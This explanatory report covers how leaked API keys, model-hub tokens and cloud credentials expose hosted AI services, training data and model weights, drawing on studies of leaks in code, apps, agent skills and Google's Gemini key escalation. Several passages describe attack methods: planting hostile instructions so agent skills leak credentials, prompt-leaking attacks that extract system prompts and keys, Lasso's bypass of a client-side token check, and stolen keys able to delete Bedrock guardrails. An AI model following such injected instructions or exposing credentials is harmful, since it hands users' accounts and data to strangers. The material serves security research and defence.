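# Stolen API keys and accounts as a route into cloud machine learning services and model artifacts

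## What credentials open in a cloud machine learning service

Most organisations that use large AI models rent the computers the models run on. A *hosted model service*, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini API or OpenAI's API, runs models for customers, who send it requests over the internet. Organisations that train their own models often also rent processors for the training and storage for the data and the resulting model. The files that make up or produce a model are its *model artifacts*. They include the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), checkpoints (copies of the weights from partway through training), the tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces), the configuration, the training data and the training code.

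A *credential* is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, an API key, an access token or a cloud access key. The service treats anyone who presents a valid credential as its owner, so a thief who has one doesn't need to find a flaw in the software. The harm depends on what the credential permits. Losing an administrator's login is far worse than losing a key that only lets a chatbot send questions to a model.

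### How a service authenticates and bills a request

An *API key* is a string that a program sends with each request so that the service can identify the account to serve and bill. An *access token* is a similar string, usually tied to a user or program and to a stated set of permissions.

To use a hosted model, a customer's program typically sends a request that names the model, includes the text to be processed and carries the key in a header, a line of information that travels with the message. OpenAI's *API Overview* and Anthropic's *Authentication*, the guide to the company's Claude API, both prescribe the same header, marked with the word "Bearer". The server then looks up the key. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for this type of credential, defines one error code for a token that has expired or been revoked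 and another for a valid token whose permissions don't cover the request. If neither error applies, the model runs, the server returns the answer and the provider adds the usage to the account's bill.

OpenAI counts usage against an organisation and a project within it. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each customer's usage tier caps monthly spending and the number of requests and tokens per minute. (Tokens here are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, not access tokens.) A thief's requests count against the owner's limits, so they can use up both the owner's money and the capacity that the owner's product needs. Google warns Gemini customers of both risks, and adds that someone with a compromised key may be able to access private resources.

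Nothing in that sequence establishes who is sending the request. A *bearer credential* works for anyone who holds it, with no further proof of identity. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief's request can therefore be identical to the owner's. The server does see the network address each request came from, and Anthropic lets customers restrict their keys to approved addresses, but customers have to turn that restriction on.

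At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business that runs Bedrock, an access key has two parts, an identifier and a secret. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* explains that programs use the pair to sign their requests. The program sends the identifier and a signature computed with the secret, but not the secret itself. This protects against someone who reads a request in transit or finds one in a log, but not against someone who copies both parts from a file and can then compute valid signatures as well as the owner can. A stolen pair is therefore about as useful to a thief as a stolen key of the kind that is sent with each request.

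### The main kinds of credential

How much damage a stolen credential can do depends on its lifetime and its *scope*, the set of actions and resources it permits. *Long-lived* credentials work until someone revokes them, while *short-lived* ones expire within minutes or hours. Security staff try to keep scope small by following *least privilege*, the rule that a credential should permit only what its task needs.

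**Provider API keys** give access to a model provider's own service. The customer usually chooses how long a key lasts. Claude keys can be set to expire after as little as three hours or never, and Anthropic does not let customers change this after creating the key. Bedrock has short-term keys, which last at most 12 hours, and long-term keys, which can last indefinitely. AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* shows a sample log entry for a new long-term key with a lifetime of 36,500 days, about a century.

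How long a stolen key works can depend on whom it belongs to. A personal Claude key stops working when its owner loses access to the organisation. The workspace key, an older type, belongs to no person or program and keeps working after its creator has left.

Provider keys vary in scope. OpenAI customers can issue a key that can only create model responses. A Claude key can do more, since the operations Anthropic lists for its API include sending messages to a model and managing uploaded files, custom skills and the configurations of automated agents. Bedrock keys work only for Bedrock operations and, according to AWS's *API keys reference*, cannot be used for Bedrock's agent or data automation operations. A short-term Bedrock key inherits the permissions of whoever generated it. AWS cautions that these can extend beyond Bedrock, although the key should not be able to use the extra permissions.

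Providers also issue administrative keys. An OpenAI Admin key lets its holder manage users, projects, audit logs and other API keys. A thief with such a key may be able to create new credentials that can keep working after the owner cancels the stolen key.

**Model-hub tokens** give access to sites where people store and share models and datasets, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types. A read token can fetch every repository that its owner can read, including the private ones of any organisation the owner belongs to. A write token can also change anything its owner can change. A fine-grained token reaches only the resources its owner selects, such as one model in one organisation. A read or write token that an employee creates for a weekend experiment therefore also gives access to the employer's private models. An organisation on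 a paid plan can choose to accept only fine-grained tokens. A leaked token works until someone deletes or refreshes it, and until then, Hugging Face warns, "anyone will be able to read or write your private repos".

**Cloud access keys** can have the widest reach, since a cloud account may hold storage, databases and training machines as well as models. A key's permissions depend on policies, which are rules that the account's administrators attach to each identity. The access keys of AWS users do not expire, but AWS also issues temporary credentials that last from a few minutes to several hours. The credentials of the root user, the identity that opened the account, allow access to everything in it.

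**Service accounts** are identities that belong to programs rather than people. The secret is not the account itself but the key or short-lived token the program uses to prove its identity, and access lasts as long as that credential is valid. The account's role determines what it may do. OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* states that a key's scopes can narrow those permissions but never extend them. AWS uses *roles* for much the same purpose as service accounts. A role has no permanent secret, and a program that takes it on receives temporary credentials.

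**User login sessions** begin when a person signs in to a cloud provider's web console or to a tool on their own machine. Anthropic's *Authentication* page for Claude Code, a programming assistant, describes the second case, in which the tool opens a browser window and the user logs in with an ordinary account, without an API key. The browser or tool then holds a credential that is used in place of the password. Until the session expires or the user ends it, this credential gives access to whatever the person can access, which in a console often includes the page for creating new API keys. Many companies require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, but the service usually checks it only at sign-in, so a thief who copies the session afterwards may never be asked for it.

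### One model from dataset to endpoint

Larkfield Mutual, an invented insurer, illustrates how a company might use several machine learning services together. It uses SageMaker, the AWS service for building and deploying models, to train a model that sorts claims letters by urgency. It keeps a private copy of the model on Hugging Face for a research partner, and it pays a model provider for a larger model that drafts replies.

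| Step | Credential | Can read | Can write | Can run a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the letters into storage | Data engineer's cloud access key | Dataset | Dataset | No |
| Explore the data, start training | Data scientist's notebook role | Dataset, model files | Dataset, model files | Yes |
| Train, save checkpoints and weights | Role of the training job | Dataset, checkpoints | Checkpoints, weights, often the dataset | No |
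| Approve a version in the registry | Manager's login session | Version records | Approval status | No |
| Put the approved version into service | Deployment program's service account | Weights | Live endpoint | Not needed |
| Sort incoming letters | Web application's role | No | No | Yes |
| Share a private copy | Model-hub write token | Private repositories | Private repositories | Not needed |
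| Draft replies | Provider API key | No weights | No weights | Yes |

The training job runs with no person present, under a role that Larkfield names when it starts the job. SageMaker uses that role's permissions to fetch the letters from one storage location and save the weights in another. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, such a role must be able to list, read and write stored files, download the software image that does the training, and record logs. In the simplest sample policy, these permissions cover every storage location that the account can reach. AWS also publishes narrower samples for similar jobs, limited to one input and one output location, but even those allow reading and writing in both, so a job with that role could overwrite its own training data.

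The notebook role has even broader access. A notebook is the interactive workspace where a data scientist experiments. AWS's *Permissions*, part of a guide to building a secure machine learning platform, gives the notebook role access to the stored data and lets it start training jobs and assign them a role of their own. One sample policy for notebooks allows every SageMaker operation, as well as reading, overwriting and deleting stored files. AWS describes the permissions in a ready-made policy, which customers can use instead of writing their own, as "fairly broad". At Larkfield, whoever takes over the notebook gets most of the access listed in the table.

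When training ends, the new version goes into a *model registry*, a store of model versions that records which one is in use. AWS's *Model Registration Deployment with Model Registry* lists what the SageMaker registry does, including tracing where a model came from, managing its approval status and deploying it. The training job may be able to register the model itself, since the policy AWS supplies for job roles includes permission to publish model packages.

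In many set-ups, changing a model version's approval status also changes which version is deployed. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, under the project templates that come with SageMaker, changing a version's status to "Approved" starts its deployment, even if the version was previously rejected. Changing the status from "Approved" to "Rejected" deploys the latest version that is still approved. Someone with permission to edit this field could therefore put a bad version in front of customers, or force a return to an old one, without opening a weight file.

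The last stage is the production *endpoint*, the address where the finished model receives requests. AWS policies separate permission to call an endpoint from permission to create or delete one. Larkfield's web application only needs permission to call the endpoint. If its credentials leak, the thief can sort letters at Larkfield's expense but do little else with the model.

### Running, copying and changing

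The table has a column for each of the three things an intruder can do with a stolen credential. Permission to call a model lets the intruder run it at the owner's expense. Read permission on stored files lets the intruder copy a dataset or a set of weights, and nothing appears to be missing because the owner still has the originals. Write permission lets the intruder change training data, weights, or the record of which version is live. These are deductions from published permissions about what a credential would allow, and they don't measure how often intruders have done it.

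Hugging Face divides permissions in nearly the same way. Its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions for new tokens, including "Inference", "Read-Only" and "Write". The presets make it easier for a customer to issue a token that can only run a model.

A key that only allows inference (running a finished model) normally gives no access to the provider's weights. The thief can send and receive text, but none of the operations in Anthropic's published list returns a weight file. On Bedrock, AWS keeps each model provider's software in separate deployment accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, so even the root user of Larkfield's account would find no copy of the provider's model there to download.

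Larkfield's own artifacts have no such separation. The dataset, checkpoints and finished weights are ordinary files in storage that Larkfield's staff and programs must be able to open, and anyone who has a cloud access key or model-hub token with the right scope can open them too. Even a provider API key can expose some of the customer's material if its scope includes uploaded files.

The table also makes the boundaries between the three look firmer than they are. A Hugging Face write token includes read access, so anyone who can change a private model can also copy it. AWS separates read and write permissions, but an identity that can start a training job and choose its role can use the job to do things its own permissions don't allow. Suppose Larkfield barred its data scientists from opening the raw letters but let them start jobs under a role that can. A thief with a data scientist's credentials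 could run a job that reads the letters and saves them somewhere those credentials can reach. An accurate estimate of what a stolen credential opens has to include its direct permissions, the roles it can give to other programs, and any new keys it can create.

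## How keys and tokens leak, and how long they keep working

A thief can often get a credential without breaking into anything, because its owner, or someone working for the owner, has already put it where strangers can read it. Researchers have found working keys in public code, mobile apps, training datasets and the configuration files of AI agents. Their studies show that credentials were exposed, and some also show that the credentials worked, but the researchers can rarely tell whether anyone misused them.

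### Source code, notebooks and web pages

A typical leak begins with a *hardcoded* credential, one written directly into the code. A developer at Larkfield Mutual, the invented insurer, might paste the company's provider API key into a script for a test, intending to move the key later. If the script then goes into a public repository on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, anyone can copy the key. Deleting the line afterwards doesn't undo the leak, because Git, the system that tracks changes to the code, keeps every earlier version. Anyone who made a fork (an independent copy of the repository) has those versions too.

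A notebook file stores the output of each step alongside the code, so a key that a data scientist once printed to the screen can stay in the saved file after it is removed from the code. A browser has to download a web page's code to run it, so any visitor can read a key in that code. Some site owners publish keys on purpose because the keys only identify the site, but some Google keys of this kind later gained access to Gemini.

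Public code and pages also end up in the datasets that people use to train models. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes how Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding exposed credentials, searched all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets. The company found 221,303 different credentials that still worked in 6,003 datasets, including keys to cloud storage, databases and cloud administration. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which Ayrey estimates covered about 3.7% of the world's population.

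A model trained on such files could also repeat a key in its answers. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) explains that models learn to predict keys like any other text, and that they reproduce strings that appear many times in their training data far more readily than rare ones. A model is therefore most likely to repeat a key that developers have copied into many repositories.

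### GitGuardian's count of public GitHub

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) is the largest regular count of leaked credentials. The company sells tools that find exposed credentials, which it calls secrets, and it scans new public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub. Some of its detectors look for the format of a known provider's keys, while others look for random-looking strings whose surroundings suggest a password or token. A machine-learning filter then discards strings that only resemble credentials, though this also loses some doubtful ones. GitGuardian counts every match for formats that are hard to mistake, but for the detectors most prone to error, it counts a secret only if its first occurrence passes a further validity check. It leaves out repositories with abnormal leak rates.

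GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets this way in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%. They included 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, the Chinese model developer. Hugging Face keys leaked more than 130,000 times, about as often as in 2024, according to GitGuardian's summary.

Much of the overall rise comes from growth in the amount of code. Public commits grew by 43% to 1.94 billion, while the number of secrets per repository hardly changed. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and notes that it now identifies the provider of keys it might once have classed as generic. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 with the improved filter to make the years comparable, but better detection may still account for part of the 81% rise in the AI figure. The growth rates for single services are less reliable.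 For keys to Brave Search, a web search service that developers connect to models, GitGuardian gives a rise of 1,255% in the report and 135% in its summary.

The study also found that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The gap between Claude Code commits and those by people alone was widest in August 2025, when Claude Code commits contained 31 secrets per thousand, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December their rate had fallen to 13 per thousand, level with the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of a newer Claude model in late September.

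This comparison doesn't show that the assistant caused the extra leaks. From April onward, Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines on average, so the rate per line of code may not have differed much. More than half of GitHub's active developers in 2025 made their first commit that year, and if newcomers relied more on assistants, inexperience would explain some of the gap. Unlabeled commits made with an assistant would also count as human.

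A scanner vendor can count strings that look like secrets in the material it can read, and can try some of them against the service to learn whether they work. It can't see the private repositories of companies that aren't its customers, recognise every secret format, or know who else has copied a key. A successful test also doesn't show how much damage the key could do. GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact, such as tokens for test environments, and it has 1.3 million secrets on file that it can't test. It also sells a remedy for leaked secrets, which is a reason to be more sceptical of how it describes the problem than of its counts.

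### Mobile apps

A developer who puts a key in a phone app gives it to everyone who installs the app. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, measured how common this is on iPhones. In October 2025 they searched the US App Store for apps that use language models and found 5,619. Six student testers went through a random sample of 1,092 and removed apps that wouldn't run, required payment or registration the testers couldn't supply, or had no working AI feature, which left 444.

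The testers then used each app's AI feature on a phone whose traffic passed through a computer they controlled. They had set the phone to trust that computer, so they could read messages that would normally be encrypted. They resent each captured request with a harmless question in place of the original, to see whether the server would answer. The test imitates someone who downloads an app and studies it on their own phone, without spying on anyone else's.

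For 282 of the 444 apps, or 64%, the replayed request produced an answer from a model.

| What the app exposed | Apps | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's API key | 54 | Call the provider directly on the developer's account |
| The developer's own server, with no credential required | 92 | Run the model through that server |
| An access token for the developer's server | 136 | Run the model through that server until the token stops working |

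Only the 54 apps in the first row, 12% of those tested, leaked an API key in the strict sense. OpenAI had issued 42 of the keys and Google seven. In 28 of these apps, the request that exposed the key also contained the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

The other developers had kept the provider's key on their own server, as providers recommend, but had not properly controlled who could use that server. A stranger can then run the model at the developer's expense without seeing the key. The 136 token cases are the most debatable, because an app has to give its user some form of access and the tester was a user. They are still a weakness because the tokens also worked outside the app, for any question the researchers chose to send. The true share of vulnerable apps could be higher than 64%, since the researchers could not read the traffic of 85 apps.

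Developers sometimes get these designs from the software kits they use. On Android, *LM-Scout* (2025) found hardcoded keys in all 22 keyboard apps in its dataset that used Tappa, a kit that adds AI features to keyboards. Tappa's sample code puts the key directly in the app, and developers who copied it often didn't know that the key gave access to a language model. Another kit's documentation included instructions to hardcode the key and no safer method.

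### Agent configuration files and skills

An AI agent is a program that uses a model and outside tools to carry out tasks, and each tool may need its own credential. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that spread in early 2025. The user lists the tools in a configuration file, often with their keys, and sometimes publishes the file with the rest of a project. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 worked. It partly blames official set-up guides, several of which show the key or database password inside the file.

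OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January 2026. Within days, GitGuardian had detected more than 180 secrets in workspaces that OpenClaw users had made public. One was a token that exposed a healthcare company's entire internal documentation. Another gave full access to a financial technology start-up's computing cluster.

Agents can also load *skills*, packages of written instructions and program files for a particular task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public catalogue. An automated search for risky handling of credentials narrowed these to 3,156. The researchers ran each one several times in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, both in normal use and with hostile instructions planted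 in the material the skill would read. Three reviewers then judged the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

Researchers concluded that 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and the remaining 437 leaked because their developers were careless. Hardcoded credentials appeared in 107 of the 437, or about 0.6% of the whole sample. Commit messages mentioned an AI assistant in 72% of those 107 cases, but without the same figure for skills that didn't leak, we can't tell whether assistants made the mistake more likely.

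A far more common fault, found in 352 skills, was printing credentials to the screen, usually for debugging. In ordinary software that output stays on the machine running the program, but agent software feeds it back to the model, and anyone who can influence the conversation may be able to ask for the credential. The person at risk is the user who installed the skill. Chen and colleagues planted fake credentials, so this part of their study shows that access is possible but doesn't record actual losses.

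Agents may also leak keys in the text they publish. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched nine days of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and found 572 strings in the format of an API key, from 101 of the 27,269 agents. The paper doesn't report testing any of the strings. Some may not be real keys, since a language model can invent a string in the right format or copy an example from a manual. The count may also include repeats, since about half of all the comments were exact duplicates. It is therefore not comparable with the 2,117 MCP credentials that GitGuardian confirmed.

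### Chats, tickets and prompts

Employees share keys in messages and support tickets. Among GitGuardian's customers, 28% of leaks in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where a company that scans only its code would miss them. Only 4% involved both code and such tools. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the leaks outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code alone. It suggests that staff often share these credentials during urgent repairs, when someone needs access quickly and nobody reviews the message.

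GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. It attributes the difference to developers being less careful when they think outsiders can't see their code. But colleagues, contractors and anyone who gets into one employee's account can read an internal repository. GitGuardian also found thousands of privately run code servers and stores of packaged software that their owners had left accessible from the internet without a login. These held 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 worked.

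Keys also leak through chatbots. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that a user who gives a chatbot a key copies it into systems built to store and retrieve text, and can't easily find out how far the copies have spread. Developers create a similar risk when they write a key into a system prompt. In tests on commercial platforms, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that over 80% of applications revealed content from their system prompts. Keys and other access secrets made up only 1.6% of the leaked information, but they included a key for the mapping company Amap that a popular travel planner used in its service.

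### Lasso's search for Hugging Face tokens

The tokens in the cases so far mostly let a stranger run a model or read a company's data. In November 2023 Lasso Security, an AI security company, looked for tokens that would give access to the models themselves. The team searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). GitHub displayed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so the team split the search into narrower ones until it could read them all. It then submitted each token to a Hugging Face service that returns the token's owner, the owner's organisations and the token's permissions.

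Hugging Face accepted 1,681 of the tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware. By Lanyado's count, the tokens of 655 users had write permission, "77 of them to various organizations", so the tokens of 77 users could change an organisation's repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reported instead that 655 organisations' tokens had write permission, which makes the threat to organisations look more than eight times as large.

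Some tokens gave read and write access to the accounts behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, model families with millions of downloads. To prove it had write access, the team created a new model repository named "test" in Meta's Llama account. The team could also write to 14 datasets that people were downloading tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. Lanyado warned that an attacker could have poisoned models used by millions. That harm is inferred from the permissions, since the post describes no change to an existing model or dataset and no misuse by anyone else.

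Lanyado says the team was able to "steal" more than ten thousand private models (the quotation marks are Lanyado's), but the post documents the download of only one, a private Microsoft model. The download used an old type of token that belonged to an organisation instead of a person. Hugging Face had announced the end of these tokens, and they no longer gave write access. Its software library refused to log in with them, but that check ran on the user's own computer. When the researchers removed the check, Hugging Face's servers still accepted the token for reading.

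Lasso informed the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, revoked their tokens and removed them from public code the same day. Hugging Face stopped the old organisation tokens from reading private models. It made larger changes in 2024, after an intruder accessed Spaces, its service for hosting applications. The company said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that it had removed organisation tokens completely and improved its ability to find and invalidate leaked tokens. It also planned to abolish the broad read and write tokens "in the near future", though its current documentation still lists both.

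Hugging Face now checks every upload for credentials. According to its *Secrets Scanning*, users receive an email only about credentials that the scanner has confirmed to work, but unconfirmed ones may also work. In 2023, someone who found other people's Hugging Face tokens had to track down each owner and hope for a reply. Now the finder can submit a token for revocation without any rights over the account. According to Hugging Face, the token stops working immediately and its owner gets an email.

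### Why leaked keys keep working

Most leaks last longer than those at Meta and Microsoft did. GitGuardian retests a set of leaked credentials that it confirmed were valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% did in January 2026. A key that still works after a few years in public is evidently unlikely to be revoked in the next year. The retests don't show how many of these working keys belong to abandoned projects that have nothing left to protect, but any that protect something valuable have been available to strangers for about four years.

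Owners leave leaked keys active mainly because revoking a key breaks whatever depends on it. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories, packaged software and an outside supplier's files, and the owner has to find and update every copy before revoking it. Missing one causes an outage that everyone notices, whereas leaving the key active does no visible harm until somebody abuses it. GitGuardian finds that many teams choose to "do nothing". If the key is built into an app, revoking it also disables every installed copy until its user updates.

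Some owners remove a leaked key from view and do nothing more. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the skills with hardcoded credentials, an unusually good response. But the same credentials were still present in more than 50 independent forks, because deleting a key from one repository doesn't remove it from the copies. GitGuardian saw about 18% of the open stores of packaged software go offline within weeks, but in several cases the credentials they had exposed still worked.

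Warnings often reach the wrong person or get no answer. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million emails in 2025 to people who had published a secret, but the person who published it may not be the one who can cancel it. Consultants, for example, often hold their clients' credentials and work from personal accounts, and developers linked to 13 consulting firms leaked 1,834 sensitive secrets. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian wrote to 600 organisations about leaked private keys of the kind that prove a website's identity, and fewer than 10% replied. The exposure ended only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued the websites' certificates, and those authorities revoked them.

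Security teams get more alerts than they have time to handle, and many start with the keys that a tool can confirm as working. GitGuardian calculates that a team that handled only those keys would ignore 46% of the secrets the company rates as critical. The rating is GitGuardian's own and supports the case for its product, but the problem is real because tools can automatically check keys only for services that someone has written a check for.

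Sometimes there is no key to revoke. Gao and colleagues warned the developers of all 282 vulnerable apps and repeated their tests 90 days later. Seventy-eight apps (28%) refused the test request, 66 (23%) still answered it, and 83 could no longer be reached. The remaining 55 returned errors or had hit a usage limit. Gao and colleagues report in their summary that 72% "remained exploitable", but that figure includes every app without a confirmed fix, even the 83 that could not be reached.

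Of the 66 apps that still responded, 31 used a server that required no credential, so to fix this the developer would have had to build a login system. Another 30 relied on tokens that the researchers had expected to expire. Thirteen of those tokens were fixed strings with no expiry, and five more had been issued without an expiry date. Six had lifetimes of 100 days or longer, including one of 100 years in an app with more than 100,000 ratings. Five apps used tokens with expiry dates that the server didn't enforce. One of these servers still accepted a one-hour token months after issuing it.

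## Keys that gain powers after they are issued

Most of the keys described so far became public by mistake, but Google told its customers to publish certain keys. Thousands of these later gave access to Gemini, although their owners hadn't changed the keys or put them anywhere new. Some Amazon Bedrock keys have also gained permissions since their owners created them.

### Google's public keys

Google Cloud customers group their services into *projects*, each with its own settings. Each API key belongs to one project. Google used one type of key for many services, including Maps and Firebase, its platform for building websites and phone apps. Leon recounts in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Firebase's security checklist said API keys are not secrets. The Maps documentation told developers to paste their key into the code of a web page.

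This advice was reasonable for those services. A browser needs the key to load the map, and Google uses the key mainly to identify which project to bill. Separate security rules protect a Firebase app's data, so hiding the key adds little protection. A stranger could still use a copied Maps key at the owner's expense, so Google let owners restrict a key to their own website. However, a script can get around this restriction by faking the header that Google checks.

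Owners could also restrict a key to named services, but by default a new key worked for every service enabled in its project, including any enabled later. The Gemini API accepted the same keys when it launched.

Suppose Larkfield Mutual put a map of its branches on its website in 2022, using an unrestricted Google API key. Three years later, a data scientist enables Gemini in the same project for an experiment. The website's key now works for Gemini too, and Google doesn't notify anyone. The data scientist may not know about the website's key, and the web developer may not know about the experiment. If Larkfield had restricted the key to Maps or run the experiment in a separate project, the key would not have gained access to Gemini.

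Leon calls this a *privilege escalation*, a flaw that gives someone more access than they should have, and rejects the view that customers had simply misconfigured their keys. Leon argues that the key was harmless when its owner published it and became sensitive only when someone enabled Gemini. This argument is most convincing for keys older than Gemini. It is weaker for newer ones because Google's console warned that an unrestricted key was open to unauthorised use, although the person who saw that warning when creating the key might not be the person who later enabled Gemini. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, also thought it "very easy" to enable Gemini billing on a public key by accident.

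### Truffle Security's scan

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, an archive of about 700 tebibytes of public web pages and their code. It found 2,863 working Google keys that Gemini also accepted. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies, recruitment firms and Google itself.

One of Google's keys was in the code of a public website for a Google product. Internet Archive copies of the page showed that the key had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Nothing in the page's code used AI. Truffle Security used the key to request the list of available models from Gemini, and the request succeeded.

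According to Leon, a stranger with such a key could read whatever the owner had stored through the Gemini API, run up charges and use up the owner's quota. The published test only listed models, which Google had confirmed was within the rules for testing, so it doesn't demonstrate all of this. But Google's documentation supports the broader claim. *Using Gemini API keys* warns that someone with a compromised key can access "your private data, such as files", and an older guide, *Get a Gemini API key*, also mentions tuned models, which a customer has adapted for a particular task.

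A thief who has access to a file may not be able to download it. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that in August 2026 Google added a note that users can download files a model has generated, but not files they have uploaded. A thief could probably still ask a model about the contents of an uploaded file, but would find it harder to get an exact copy.

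The scan counted 2,863 keys exposed on the web, but it doesn't show how many of them strangers had used. It also missed keys on pages Common Crawl hadn't saved and keys in phone apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that Quokka, a mobile security firm, found Google keys in 39.5% of the 250,000 apps in its database, more than 35,000 different keys in all. That total includes all kinds of Google keys, so the number that could access Gemini may be much smaller.

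### Google's response

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended, which was correct in the narrow sense that each key did what its project's settings allowed. Truffle Security objected and sent examples from Google's own websites. On 2 December Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug and raised its severity. It also asked for the full list of keys. In January 2026 it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation that gave read access to a single service.

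By 12 December, Google had begun to block known exposed keys from using Gemini and had set up a system to find more. The general fix took until the summer of 2026, and by then developers were reporting large bills run up on their Gemini keys.

To fix this problem, Google introduced a new type of key. The older type, which Google calls a *standard key*, identifies the project to bill but not the caller. An *authorization key*, or auth key, belongs to a service account, and Google handles each request under that account's identity. By default, it works only for Gemini. According to Tech Dev Notes, every key created from 28 May 2026 in Google AI Studio, the company's website for Gemini developers, is an auth key.

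An auth key is still a bearer credential. Google says it can quickly stop a key that it detects as leaked. However, Google's usage metrics for service accounts don't include requests made with auth keys, so an owner who checks only those metrics won't see a thief's requests.

Auth keys did not fix the problem of old keys already on websites, so Google restricted those separately. From 7 May, it blocked unrestricted keys that had been dormant for a long time. According to Google's announcement, Gemini stopped accepting all unrestricted keys on 19 June. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) adds that anyone creating a key in the Google Cloud console must now choose at least one service the key may use.

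The June change fixed the original flaw, so Larkfield's unrestricted Maps key would no longer open Gemini, even if someone enabled Gemini in its project. Standard keys whose restrictions expressly allowed Gemini still worked, including any left on public pages. If the change broke an AI feature that shared an unrestricted key with a public map, the developer's quickest repair might be to add Gemini to that key's list of permitted services, which would expose Gemini again. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key ... in your frontend safe?*, a guide from a company that checks websites for exposed keys, warns against this repair.

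### The September deadline

Google planned to finish the job in September 2026 by rejecting all standard keys, restricted or not. It doesn't appear to have done so.

In mid-September Google's documentation still gave that deadline. On 26 September, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google had removed the notice from both pages that carried it. Later evidence makes it unlikely that Google removed the notice because the change had taken effect. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November and based on Google's documentation, tells developers whose Gemini requests have started failing that they can restrict the old key or create a new one. Restricting the old key would be useless if Gemini rejected every standard key. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, has no entry about standard keys between 27 October and 3 December.

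None of these records includes a new date or a reason, so Google may have postponed the change or dropped it. Until Google ends support for standard keys, a public key that explicitly allows Gemini remains a risk.

Google has also begun to require proof that a request comes from a genuine app. Firebase AI Logic lets phone apps and websites send requests to Gemini through Firebase. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reported that Firebase would begin to reject these requests if they lacked such proof. This would block a stranger who had only copied the key, but also real users with an old version of the app that lacked the check, so Firebase let developers delay the change until 21 January 2027.

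### Bedrock's long-term and short-term keys

In July 2025 AWS introduced API keys for Bedrock, which a program sends with each request instead of signing it. *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, from the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the console offers long-term and short-term keys side by side but creates them in very different ways.

When a customer requests a long-term key in the console, AWS creates a new user in the customer's account and gives it a ready-made set of permissions, the policy AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess. AWS then creates a credential for that user and displays it as the API key. A customer can also create a long-term key for an existing user. In both cases, the key has the same Bedrock permissions as its user.

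| | Long-term key from the console | Short-term key |
|---|---|---|
| How it is made | AWS creates a user and a credential for it | Software on the customer's computer signs a request in advance |
| Whose permissions it has | The new user's | Those of whoever generated it |
| Lifetime | One day or more, or no expiry | Up to 12 hours |
| What AWS's activity log shows | Creation and use | Use only |

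The "limited" policy includes more than half of all Bedrock permissions, according to Wiz. One of them lets the holder create and delete *guardrails*, the filters that a customer sets up to block unwanted requests and answers. A program that only sends questions to a model doesn't need this permission. Anyone who stole the program's key could remove the filters as well as run the model, although Wiz doesn't describe a case of this happening.

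The owner chooses whether a long-term key expires. At first, administrators could not set a maximum lifetime for keys that other people created, but AWS had added a way to do so by early September 2025. By then, Wiz had already found leaked keys in public GitHub repositories, the first within two weeks of the launch.

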